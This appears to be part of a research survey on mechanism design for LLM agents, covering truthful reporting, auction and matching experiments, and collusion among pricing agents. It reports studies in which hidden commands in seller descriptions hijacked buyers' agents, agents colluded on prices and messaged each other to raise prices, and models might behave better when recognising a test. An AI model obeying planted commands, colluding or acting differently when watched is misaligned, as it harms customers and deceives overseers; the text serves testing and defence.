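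This variability matters if agents dislike risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that a score can be proper for an agent that cares only about its average payoff but not for a risk-averse one. For example, if an agent values each payment at its square root and has no other income, a belief of 0.8 leads it to report about 0.74 under the Brier score. The designer can correct for this by transforming the payments, but only if it knows the agent's attitude to risk. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) estimated this attitude from the contracts that LLMs accepted or declined, and found that their choices were roughly rational given their stated chances of success.

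Credits also have to matter to the agent. The payments fail if selection matters to it and credits don't, which could happen if training rewarded a model for getting its answers accepted, or if an outside provider earned money per task but couldn't exchange its credits for anything. If neither matters, the agent has no reason to exaggerate, and the payments are unnecessary but harmless. A developer can avoid credits by using the score in training, as *AlphaBet* (2026) does for forecasting agents, but a coordinator can't train another firm's model.

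Even when these conditions hold, both compensated rules are vulnerable to collusion and have unbalanced payments, as VCG does. The coordinator may also have to pay scores to agents it rejects. The guarantee covers only one round at a time, and it doesn't cover an agent that writes a different answer because of the payments.

### Correcting confidence instead of paying for honesty

Calibration-based task auctions use past results to correct agents' confidence reports. In *Agora*, each model states its confidence on a step of a task, and a calibrator converts that figure into an estimated success rate based on the accuracy of similar past reports. The system then picks the model with the highest value of

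(calibrated confidence)^γ − β × cost

where γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the effect of small differences at high confidence, and β sets how much cost matters.

Calibration reduced grok-4-1's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.222 to 0.023. On a visual mathematics test, choosing between two models by raw confidence gave 49.3% accuracy, worse than the 53.3% of the better model alone. Calibration raised the accuracy to 55.3%. On scientific coding, the calibrated system beat the better model by only 0.2 points, perhaps because the calibrator was trained on competitive programming.

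*Agora* treats overconfidence as an error with a stable pattern. If a model is right 70% of the time when it reports 0.9, the calibrator can replace 0.9 with 0.7. But if an agent reports 0.99 on every task to win more work, the calibrator can only substitute its average success rate, and the coordinator can no longer tell its good answers from its bad ones. In their game, Arghal and colleagues estimated that a trusting user lost 68% of the possible gains from delegation because of the LLM's false reports, and that 71% of this loss came from missing information that no correction could recover.

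Calibration is still a sensible choice for a company that runs its own models and doesn't reward them for being selected. It needs past answers with known results but no credits, charges or calculator. An outside provider could manipulate calibration by understating its confidence while the calibrator is learning, so that the calibrator later raises the provider's reported confidence.

### When nobody can check the answer

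A Brier score needs a result, and some questions never get one, such as whether a supplier handled a complaint reasonably. Peer prediction pays an agent according to how well its answer helps predict another agent's answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt the method to LLMs. A separate model, the expert, predicts agent B's answer before and after seeing agent A's. A's score is

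log P(B's answer given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

If A's answer raises the expert's probability for what B said from 0.5 to 0.8, A earns 0.47. If it lowers that probability to 0.2, A loses 0.92.

When all the agents and experts start with the same beliefs about how answers relate, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher score. When their starting beliefs differ, the result holds approximately if the groups of agents and experts are large and varied. Qiu and colleagues also used the scores to train an 8-billion-parameter model that malicious fine-tuning had made less truthful. The training restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when the expert was about one-sixtieth the model's size.

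The main weakness for a firm whose agents all run on one model is shared error. Two copies that make the same mistake predict each other very well, so the score rewards the mistake. The scores also don't offset the benefit of being selected, so a coordinator that uses them to fill limited places still has the cutoff problem.

Another approach lets an LLM read everyone's reports, decide the outcome and set the payments. *Natural Language Mechanisms via Self-Resolution with Foundation Models* (Della Penna, 2024) shows that honesty is an equilibrium if the LLM judges well enough and the agents' information overlaps enough that a lie would conflict with the other reports. But the proof assumes that agents care only about their payments, so it doesn't cover agents that benefit from being selected.

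A persuasive report may also sway the LLM that grades it. In *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), Della Penna argues that an adviser's report should influence the decision but not the verdict that determines the adviser's pay. Honest advice survives if

m > D + 2Lε

Here m is how much more honesty pays than the best lie when the report doesn't affect the verdict, D is the adviser's stake in the decision, and L is how much the payment can vary with the verdict. ε is the most by which the adviser's report can change the probability of any set of verdicts. With m = 0.3, D = 0.1 and L = 1, honesty remains the adviser's best choice if ε is below 0.1. Multiplying all payments by ten raises that limit only to 0.145, and no payment can raise it to 0.15, because larger payments also increase the reward for influencing the verdict. A checking agent should therefore reach its verdict from delivery records,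 audits or other agents' reports before it reads the explanation it is grading.

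## Testing whether LLM agents report truthfully

Under a strategy-proof rule, an agent acting alone can't gain by misreporting, but it may still misreport, as people often do. Such a false report is an error, so to find out whether an agent would lie for gain, a deployer also has to test it under a rule that rewards lying. Results so far vary so much with the model and the wording of the rules that a deployer can't rely on someone else's test.

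### Two models in the same auction

Albayaydh and Zhao ran a second-price auction with the same values as the production-slot example: 90, 65 and 40. With each of two models, the agent with the value of 90 won all 30 auctions. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B did so once, and its winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. If the other agents bid close to 65 and 40, none of its 29 false bids changed the winner or the price. With a closer rival, the agent could have lost the slot by bidding too low or paid more than the slot was worth by bidding too high.

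Albayaydh and Zhao's layer for checking messages on the A2A channel ran throughout. It sends back any message that breaks a fixed rule. It flags but passes on messages that are only odd, such as an offer worse for the sender than its last one. In the auction format, each bidder must also first send a hash, a short code computed from its bid and a random number. It reveals the bid only after bidding closes, so it can't change the bid after learning what others offered. The false bids broke none of these rules, so the layer let them through.

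Albayaydh and Zhao also tested the layer on bargaining. Two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other had the opposite values, so the best division was worth 400 in total and an even split 300. With a fixed message format, Llama 3.1 8B's agreements averaged 75.8% of the maximum, barely better than an even split (75%). Adding the checks raised the average to 78.2% and cut the standard deviation from 15.2 points to 8.3. For Llama 4 Scout, the checks barely changed the average (82.8% with them, 83.5% without), and the standard deviation fell only from 6.6 to 5.8. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that checking made outcomes more predictable for both models, but with 30 trials per condition, chance could explain the drop for Scout.

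Researchers got some early measurements wrong because their software misread the agents' replies. At first, only 70% of Llama 3.1 8B's free-form negotiations seemed to succeed. After the researchers corrected the parser and reran the test, the rate rose to 90%, and when they read the three remaining failures, they found that two were agreements. The parser also took the first number in each of Llama 4 Scout's replies as the bid when the bid came last, which made the model look less truthful than it was. Testers should therefore keep full transcripts and read every apparent misreport before counting it.

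### LLM bidders and human bidders

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared five models with people in seven kinds of auction. They measured the average distance between a bid and the bid that theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. The human figures are reconstructed from published statistics, so small differences between people and models mean little.

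| Auction | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3 8B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 38.2 | 0.1 |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 54.9 | 0.2 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 53.1 | 1.4 |
| Open clock, related values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |
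| Closed clock, related values | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 53.7 | 30.2 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 32.3 | 14.8 |

Most figures in the first five rows come from about 90 bids. The GPT-4o figures for the sealed-bid auctions come from nearly 300, and the clock figures for Claude and Gemini come from only 46. Most common-value figures come from about 30. A dash means the model produced eight or fewer usable bids.

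Like people, the three large models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) bid closer to the recommended amount when the winner paid the second-highest bid than when the winner paid its own bid. But they often erred in the opposite direction from people. In the second-price auction with independent values, 67% of people's bids were above their values, while 81% of GPT-4o's wrong bids were below its value. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, bid almost perfectly whenever each agent knew its own value.

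It did much worse in the common-value auctions, where the item is worth the same to everyone but each bidder has only a rough estimate. Two retailers bidding for the same batch of a new product might be in this position. The winner has usually overestimated the item's value, so a bidder that ignores this tends to overpay. Strategy-proofness does not prevent this, because the item's value to one bidder depends on what the others know. An agent that passes a test with known private values could still overpay in such a market.

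### What the auctioneer tells the bidders

In *InfoBid* (Yin, 2025), GPT-4o agents always bid their exact value when the auctioneer told them what it was. Each setting was tested in 100 rounds of a second-price auction with ten bidders, whose values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. In Shah and colleagues' experiment with independent values, only 31% of GPT-4o's bids came within 2% of the value. Yin's prompt called the agent a rational bidder and asked it to estimate its value before bidding. Yin also used a temperature of 0, which makes a model's answers less random, while Shah and colleagues used 0.5. Any of these differences, or the number of bidders, might explain the gap.

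Agents bid less truthfully when the auctioneer told them only whether they were in the high-value or low-value group of bidders than when it told them nothing about their value. Those in the high group tended to bid less than their own estimate of the item's value, and those in the low group tended to bid more. Telling agents their group's average value as well reduced both errors. Agents who were told nothing bid exactly what they estimated.

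Yin compared each bid with the agent's own estimate of its value, which could be wrong. Agents in the high group typically estimated 0.75, whatever the group's lower cutoff. When the group contained only values above 0.8, the average value was 0.9, so even an agent that bid its estimate of 0.75 would bid 0.15 too little. If a firm can calculate a slot's value, it should do so in ordinary code and give the agent the number.

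### Obvious strategy-proofness and clock auctions

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, it takes some reasoning to see why honesty is best. Agent B, which values the slot at 65, might lose with an honest bid and gain nothing. If it bids 80, it might win at a price near zero and gain almost 65. The advantage of the honest bid becomes clear only when B compares the two bids against the same rival bids, one case at a time.

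An ascending clock auction removes that step. The price starts at zero and rises, and at every price each agent says whether it stays or leaves. The last agent left wins and pays the price at which the previous agent left. While the price is below 65, B gains nothing by leaving, and it can't do worse than that by staying and planning to leave at 65. Once the price passes 65, B still gains nothing by leaving, but it can't do better by staying.

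Economists call a rule obviously strategy-proof if, wherever an agent could first depart from the honest strategy, the worst outcome of continuing honestly is at least as good for the agent as the best outcome of departing. Shengwu Li introduced the term in 2017.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested whether this helps LLMs, using three bidders with values between $0 and $49. The average underbid fell from $5.30 in the sealed-bid auction to $0.30 with the clock for Gemma 3 27B, from $3.30 to $0.50 for GPT-4o, from $1.60 to $1.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from $0.50 to $0.10 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest single errors, of $10 to $20, also mostly disappeared.

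Even the largest average error costs the bidder little. An agent with a value of $40 and two honest rivals expects to gain about $8.89 from an honest bid and $8.46 from one that is $5.30 too low. A clock auction is more useful to a firm that needs accurate reports, for example to give a slot to the customer that values it most. A firm buying transport can run the clock downward, and each carrier's agent stays in until the price falls to that carrier's cost.

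Clock auctions take many more steps. With increments of $0.50, an agent with a value of $40 has to answer about 80 times. In Shah and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini stated the best strategy but never completed the clock procedure, so there were no bids to measure. The auctioneer could let an agent name its exit price once and have code drop out at that price, but this is the same as a sealed bid. Shah and colleagues tested this version by describing the sealed bid as an automatic exit price on a rising clock. GPT-4o's average error fell from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but Gemini's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. The share of Claude's bids within 2% of its value also fell, from 28% to 7%, because the new description led it to bid slightly low almost every time.

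### Instructions that help and instructions that hurt

Zhu and colleagues also kept the sealed bid and changed only the text around it. The table shows the average distance in dollars between bid and value across the four models.

| Change to the prompt | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Lay out what happens if the agent wins or loses, and say that the bid doesn't set the price | 3.20 | 1.29 |
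| Say that the bid decides whether the agent wins, and the others' bids decide what it pays | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| Ask the agent to consider the worst case for each bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| Call the payment a "price to win" that the other bids set | 3.20 | 3.55 |
| Ask the agent to think about what the others will do | 3.16 | 3.93 |
| Tell the agent that it is averse to risk | 3.20 | 4.71 |

The first two changes helped all four models. Each result would be unlikely to arise by chance if it were the only one tested (p < 0.02), but Zhu and colleagues tested 20 changes, and after they corrected for that, both fell just short of statistical significance. The last two changes made bidding worse, and those results remained significant after the correction.

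The agents' most common plan was to bid just below their value to keep a profit margin. That plan suits an auction in which the winner pays its own bid, but the models seem to have carried it over to a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The most useful instruction therefore states that a winner can't reduce the price it pays by bidding less. An auctioneer can put this in the published rules, where every bidder's agent will read it. Asking agents to predict their rivals' behavior encourages guessing that a second-price rule should make unnecessary.

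Better bids did not come with better explanations. None of the 600 plans written under the second change repeated that change's point about winning and paying. The worst-case instruction raised the share of plans that discussed the worst case from 2% to 43% but hardly changed the bids. A deployer should judge an agent by its reports and give little weight to how well it explains them.

Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose models that still made errors. They note that more capable models already bid close to their values, which leaves little for better instructions to fix.

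### Matching rules and free negotiation

Some allocations use rankings instead of money. Suppose carriers rank the routes they want and the owners of the routes rank the carriers. Under deferred acceptance, each carrier applies to its first choice. Each owner provisionally accepts the best applicant so far and rejects the rest, which then apply to their next choice. Acceptances become final only when the applications stop. Being rejected by its first choice doesn't hurt a carrier's chances at its other choices, so it can't do better than to rank routes honestly. Under the Boston mechanism, once common in school admissions, each acceptance is final immediately. A carrier that fails to get a popular first choice may find its second choice already taken, so it can gain by ranking a safer route first.

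Hoshino and colleagues compared five such rules against free negotiation, using GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five applicants and five partners knew everyone's preferences, which made a profitable lie as easy as possible to find. They ran each setting 100 times. Deferred acceptance produced a stable result, in which no applicant and partner would both prefer each other to their assigned matches, in at least 86% of runs in every setting. When the agents negotiated in randomly assigned pairs for up to 30 rounds, even the best setting produced stable results in only 60% of runs. Results were stable much more often when applicants could choose whom to contact, reaching 99% or 100% of runs in a few settings, but most settings still did worse than deferred acceptance.

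Under random serial dictatorship, in which applicants pick in random order from what is left, 99% to 100% of LLM reports were honest, compared with 40% to 60% of human reports in earlier experiments with different instructions. Under deferred acceptance, in the settings with a close human comparison, the honesty rate was 95% for LLMs and about 55% for people. Under a more efficient variant that isn't strategy-proof, it was 87% for LLMs and about 70% for people. The exception was Gemini under top trading cycles, a strategy-proof rule in which applicants trade places in line. Its honesty rate there was usually only 70% to 90%, perhaps because the procedure is harder to follow.

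Under the Boston mechanism, the agents misreported often, and doing so usually got them a partner they liked at least as much as the one they would have got by reporting truthfully. Under the efficient variant, false reports often got them a worse partner, even when a different false report would have got them a better one. The 87% honesty rate there may therefore be partly due to the agents' failure to find the right lie, and a better model might find it.

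Wording mattered here too. Agents were less honest when the prompt described job seekers and companies than when it described the same problem with parents and nurseries. Some agents named the rule or its best strategy without being told either, so they probably knew both from training. A firm that invents its own allocation rule can't count on agents already knowing the rule or how best to respond to it.

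A short explanation can reduce misreporting. When Zhu and colleagues told agents that a rejection under deferred acceptance only moves them on to their next choice, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 4.2% to 0.2%. Breaking the ranking into an obviously strategy-proof series of questions had less clear benefits. Gemini and GPT-4o made no errors, but Claude answered 8.2% of the questions wrongly.

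### An open marketplace

Most online markets have no strategy-proof rule. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, simulates such a market. Customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for one of their offers. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, and each experiment ran five times.

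In one experiment, researchers added false claims and hidden commands to the customer's agent to some businesses' descriptions. The false claims included invented awards and reviews, and warnings about food poisoning at rivals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to the business with the hidden command. How much a seller gains from such deception can therefore depend heavily on which model the buyer uses. The experiment didn't test whether sellers' agents would lie on their own.

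The customers' agents also chose the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and market, and rarely chose the third. A business could therefore gain more from replying quickly than from offering a better price. A marketplace could remove this advantage by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses.

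### A procedure for measuring regret

A deployer can test an agent in five steps:

1. Fix the agent's private information and the other agents' reports, and include cases where a small misreport would change the outcome.
2. Use code to calculate the agent's payoff from every report it could make. The most it could gain over an honest report is its regret from honesty in that case.
3. Run the agent without showing it these payoffs, and compare its report with the honest one and the most profitable one.
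4. Change the prompt, the model and the counterpart one at a time.
5. Repeat the same cases after every change to the model or the prompt.

The shortage example shows how the second and third steps separate errors from profitable lies. A supplier has 100 cases, a rival orders 80, and the agent's principal needs 40. Each case costs 6 and sells for 10, and the principal must pay for whatever it receives. The table shows how much each order changes the principal's profit compared with an honest order of 40.

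| Order | Change in profit, proportional rationing | Change in profit, uniform allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 48 | +16.7 | −48 |
| 53.3 | +26.7 | −60 |
| 60 | +9.5 | −60 |
| 80 | −33.3 | −60 |

An agent that orders about 53 under the first rule and 40 under the second is following its incentives. One that orders 80 under both loses money each time, which suggests an error rather than a profitable lie. One that orders 40 under both is honest even when lying would earn it more, but that may change if the model is replaced.

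*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou et al., 2026) describes a similar test for voting. It consists of 600 small elections under five voting rules, and a program tries every ballot the agent could cast. The program can then distinguish three kinds of lie: those that succeed, those that fail although another lie would have worked, and those told when no lie could have helped. The paper gives baseline figures but no results for LLMs. Agents in the test would see all the other ballots, so a deployer whose agents won't have such information should average the payoff of each possible report over what the other agents might report.

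Zero regret in every case tested doesn't prove that a rule is strategy-proof. *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025) describes a rule that an LLM wrote to place two facilities in a five-agent setting. The rule was strategy-proof in that setting but not in general. Suppose six shops stand at kilometers 0, 1, 10, 11, 12 and 13 of a road, and the first three count five times as much as the others. The rule puts depots at kilometers 1 and 12, so the shop at kilometer 10 is 2 kilometers from the nearest one. If that shop claims to be at 11.5, the second depot moves there, 1.5 kilometers from the shop's true location. This flaw could be found because the rule's code was readable. A firm should prefer a rule that has been proven strategy-proof and use tests to check the software and the agents.

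### How many runs a test needs

If an agent misreports with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing no misreport in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Llama 4 Scout bid truthfully in all 30 auctions, but this result is still consistent with a false-bid rate of up to 9.5%, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound. For larger tests with no false bids, the bound is about 3/n, where n is the number of auctions.

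| Misreport rate to rule out | Runs needed with no misreport | Runs needed with one misreport |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The tester should choose the number of runs in advance. Someone who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will pass too many agents.

The runs also have to differ, because repeating one case 59 times may show little more than that the model repeats its answer. At a temperature of 0.5, about 40% of the sealed-bid plans that Zhu and colleagues collected were exact copies of another plan by the same model for the same prompt and value. Drawing new private values for each run gives a much better estimate of how the agent behaves across cases.

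Testing three prompts, two models and three counterparts makes 18 combinations, or 1,062 runs at 59 each. For 95% confidence in all 18 results together, each combination needs 115 runs, or 2,070 in total. These runs needn't be expensive, as Shah and colleagues spent less than $400 on their GPT-4o experiments with more than 5,000 bidders.

Comparing two versions of a model takes more runs than checking a single version against a limit. A deployer needs about 140 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misreports from 5% to 15%. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that a new model could change how every negotiation works without any sign of it in the messages. The deployer should therefore record the exact model version with each test and, where the vendor allows it, keep using the old version until the new one passes.

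### What simulated agents cannot show

In a simulation, the tester knows the truth because they wrote the agent's private information. A deployed agent works out a cost or forecast from records, and often nobody knows the right figure. A false report may come from a bad estimate, a misunderstanding of the rule or an attempt to gain an advantage, and the report alone can't show which. A firm can learn more by occasionally giving its own agents cases with known answers, such as a job it has already timed.

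The firm can't test whether another company's agent reports truthfully, because it doesn't see that agent's prompt or model. Testing the same model with a prompt the firm wrote itself is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when its owner has told it to drive a hard bargain. The firm can only test its own agent against a range of possible counterparts, including one scripted to lie whenever lying benefits it.

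Most of these experiments also don't test how agents behave after learning from past dealings. Bansal and colleagues' agents didn't learn from earlier trades, and Shah and colleagues' main tests were single auctions. Over months of trading, a counterpart may discover which lies work, or two agents may begin to collude. Tests of one agent at a time can't detect collusion. A capable model may also recognize an artificial auction as a test and behave better than it would in real use.

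Simulated bidders are also poor substitutes for people. Shah and colleagues recommend them only for ranking auction formats by difficulty, and only after checking that the models reproduce known human rankings. If people will still bid for some suppliers, a firm could use LLMs to choose two or three promising formats, but it would need to test human bidders to learn the size and direction of their errors.

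## Preventing collusion among pricing and bidding agents

Neither strategy-proof rules nor tests of single agents protect against collusion. Agents can collude by making a deal, as in a rigged auction, or without communicating, when each keeps its price high because it expects the others to do the same.

### Bidding rings

In the earlier second-price auction for a production slot, agent A valued the slot at 90 and agent B at 65. If B bid no more than agent C's 40, A would pay 40 instead of 65, and A and B could share the 25 saved. Economists call a group of bidders who collude like this a bidding ring. B loses nothing by joining, because it would have lost the auction anyway.

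The second-price rule also makes the ring stable. A still bids 90, so B can't profit by breaking the deal and outbidding A, and A can tell from the price whether B kept its promise. If the winner paid its own bid, A would have to bid just above 40, say 41, to benefit from the deal. B could then win the slot with a bid of 42 and gain 23, about twice its half of the saving. A supplier that worries more about rings than about misreports may therefore prefer to charge the winner its own bid, even though that rule isn't strategy-proof.

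A reserve price, below which the supplier won't sell, limits how much the ring can save by colluding. With a reserve of 60, the ring saves only 5. But if nobody values the slot at 60 or more, it stays empty and the supplier earns nothing from it.

### Patience and detection

Sellers can keep prices high without a deal if each expects a price cut to start a price war. Suppose two suppliers each earn 50 a week at a high price. One that undercuts the other earns 80 that week, but afterwards both price competitively and earn 20. If a supplier values next week's profit at δ times the same profit now, keeping the high price is worth 50/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth 80 + 20δ/(1 − δ). The high price lasts if

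50 ≥ 80(1 − δ) + 20δ, so δ ≥ 30/60 = 0.5

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the general threshold that both sellers have to meet. It equals the one-time gain from undercutting divided by the difference between the undercutting profit and the price-war profit. The paper also considers a seller that notices its rival's price cuts only with probability ρ. The threshold in the example then becomes 1/(1 + ρ), which is 0.67 if the seller notices half of the cuts and 0.91 if it notices one in ten.

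Software that changes prices every hour waits so little for the next period's profit that impatience will rarely stop it from colluding, but poor information about rivals' prices might. The sellers must also settle on a high price without discussing it. Competitive pricing is an equilibrium too, so in theory high prices can last but won't necessarily arise.

### Two pricing agents

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, revised August 2026) tested whether LLM agents reach such prices on their own. Two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 periods. Each unit cost 1. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain in a single period by changing its price alone, was 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' joint profit, was 1.92. Each agent knew its costs but not the demand formula. It saw up to 100 past periods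 of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, along with plans and insights it had written for itself. The agents could communicate only through prices, and their instructions didn't mention that the competitor was a program.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority and asked the agent to explore different strategies. The first added that the agent shouldn't do anything that undermines profitability. The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs with each prompt, prices generally ended above the competitive level, but they were much higher with the first prompt, which also brought profits close to the monopoly level. The reminder in the second prompt wasn't new information, since agents given the first prompt also knew that lower prices sell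 more. A firm could easily choose the first prompt without intending to collude.

Agents with the first prompt also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to an early period, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, the price was 0.039 higher on average, or about 4% of the monopoly markup. Implanting sentences about undercutting, with the insights again erased, lowered the price by 0.038, so the erasure alone can't explain both results. The effect is small next to the total markup. With the second prompt, the sentences about price wars raised prices by 0.058, while prices ended about 0.22 above the competitive level. But the test measured only one period's price, and small increases could build on one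 another.

Agents using a newer model, GPT-5.2, behaved similarly in February 2026. With the first prompt, they averaged a price of 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Prompt wording also affected profits in repeated auctions where two GPT-4 agents valued the item equally and the winner paid its own bid. Agents reminded that low bids mean higher profits each earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that high bids win more often.

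### More sellers and different models

Keppo and colleagues used the same kind of market with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and stated each agent's patience in its prompt. Two agents with a discount factor of 0.95 priced 22% above the competitive level. Two agents with a discount factor of 0 priced competitively, and a pair with one of each priced 10% above the competitive level.

They reported increases of 36% with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. However, they compared all of these prices with the competitive price for two sellers, although that price falls as sellers enter. Recalculating it from their demand formula gives larger increases:

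| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Reported increase | Increase over the right competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers therefore reached the monopoly price, and five still charged well above the competitive one. The five-seller figure is the lowest of the five prices in the last period, because those runs never settled. Five sellers seem to have done worse because they had trouble agreeing on a price. Impatience can't explain it, since by the formula above they need a discount factor of only about 0.62 to sustain the monopoly price, and theirs was 0.95.

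Four sellers can collude much more successfully with some models than with others. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran four-seller markets with the cheapest models from four vendors. When all four sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion. The share was 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 24% for DeepSeek's model and −15% for GPT-5 nano. The negative share means the sellers earned less than they would have by competing.

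Mixing models made no significant difference on average. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92%, more than either model did alone, while markets with one seller of each model captured 2%. A buyer therefore can't assume that suppliers using different vendors' models will compete. In mixed markets, DeepSeek and Claude sellers earned more than Gemini sellers by pricing slightly below them. Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00, higher than the other models usually did.

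### Sellers that can send messages

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) studied markets in which both buyers and sellers name prices. Five sellers with a cost of 80 and five buyers with a value of 100 could each trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. When a buyer's bid reached a seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. In half the sessions, the sellers could message one another.

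GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more and asked for higher prices when they could send messages. The average trade price was 90.52 with messages and 87.71 without, while total seller profit was 451 with messages and 613 without. The 95% intervals overlap for both measures. Dividing profit by the margin per lot suggests about 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. The sellers apparently insisted on prices that buyers wouldn't pay.

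With five buyers and five sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' market, every price from 80 to 100 balances supply and demand. They treat any price above 90 as higher than competitive, but a price of 92 may only reflect tough bargaining. The messages are better evidence of collusion than the prices, because some sellers openly discussed what to charge.

Pressure from the principal had a larger effect than messages. When the chief executive threatened in a note to decommission sellers with poor margins, the average trade price rose to 96.26. It was almost the same, at 96.16, when the sellers also knew that an overseer was reading their messages. A firm that writes such threats into a sales agent's prompt may encourage collusion without meaning to.

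### Collusion or poor play

In the theory of collusion, sellers keep prices high because they expect a price cut to bring retaliation. An agent that never tries a lower price, or that just copies its rival, can end up with a high price without expecting retaliation. Economists have had the same dispute about Q-learning, an older method in which software learns prices by trial and error. Some of its apparent collusion may come from too little exploration.

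The evidence that LLM agents follow the theory is mixed. Keppo and colleagues' agents priced competitively when told that only current profit mattered, as the theory predicts. Yet when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit is always better than later profit, the average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. That instruction gave no discount factor, so the agents may have read it as a very mild preference for earlier profit. Agents with the first prompt also tended to follow their rival's price, but weakly. When the rival's price was 0.10 higher, the agent's own price was about 0.01 higher in the next period.

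Some high prices are clearly mistakes. In four of Lee's 20 all-Gemini markets, every seller stayed at its opening price of 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. Each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. Even a permanent price war would have raised their profits, so fear of one was not a good reason to stay at 3.00. The agents nevertheless called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. In 14 of the 20 all-GPT markets, prices drifted to around 3 without settling.

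Even in the successful markets, there was little sign that sellers punished undercutting. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers cut their prices after only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude sellers after only 18%. A seller could often have undercut them without retaliation, which suggests that habit kept prices up as much as any threat did.

Customers pay too much in either case, so Keppo and colleagues judge collusion by prices rather than by how the agents reason. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. Hiding rivals' prices weakens a threat of retaliation but won't make an agent try a lower price. But a seller whose agent is stuck at 3.00 is losing money and has its own reason to fix it. A tester can distinguish the two cases by forcing one agent to undercut the others for a few periods. If the others cut their prices in response and later return to the old level, they are behaving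 as the theory describes. If they don't react, the tester can check whether the price cut was profitable and whether the agents ever discover this on their own.

### Remedies and their measured effects

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies in Fish and colleagues' market, using DeepSeek-V3.1. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested enforced rules in a Cournot market, where firms choose quantities and the price falls as total output rises. The table lists their results with those of the earlier experiments. The measures differ between rows, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

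| Remedy | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt warning that someone monitors the market (Garra) | Price, where 0 is competitive and 1 is monopoly | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Expected damages deducted from profit (Garra) | Same | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| A third seller with random prices (Garra) | Same, with benchmarks recalculated for the third seller | 0.57 | −0.37 |
| Hiding the rival's prices from one seller (Keppo and colleagues) | Price above competitive level | 22% | 7% |
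| Pairing an LLM with Q-learning (Keppo and colleagues) | Same | 22% | 2% to 8% |
| Four different LLMs (Lee) | Share of extra profit captured | 40% | 2% |
| No messages between sellers (Agrawal and colleagues) | Average trade price | 90.52 | 87.71 |
| Monitored messages, with limits after a violation (Agrawal and colleagues) | Same | 90.52 | 86.24 |
| Fines and suspensions (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues) | Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 5.6% |

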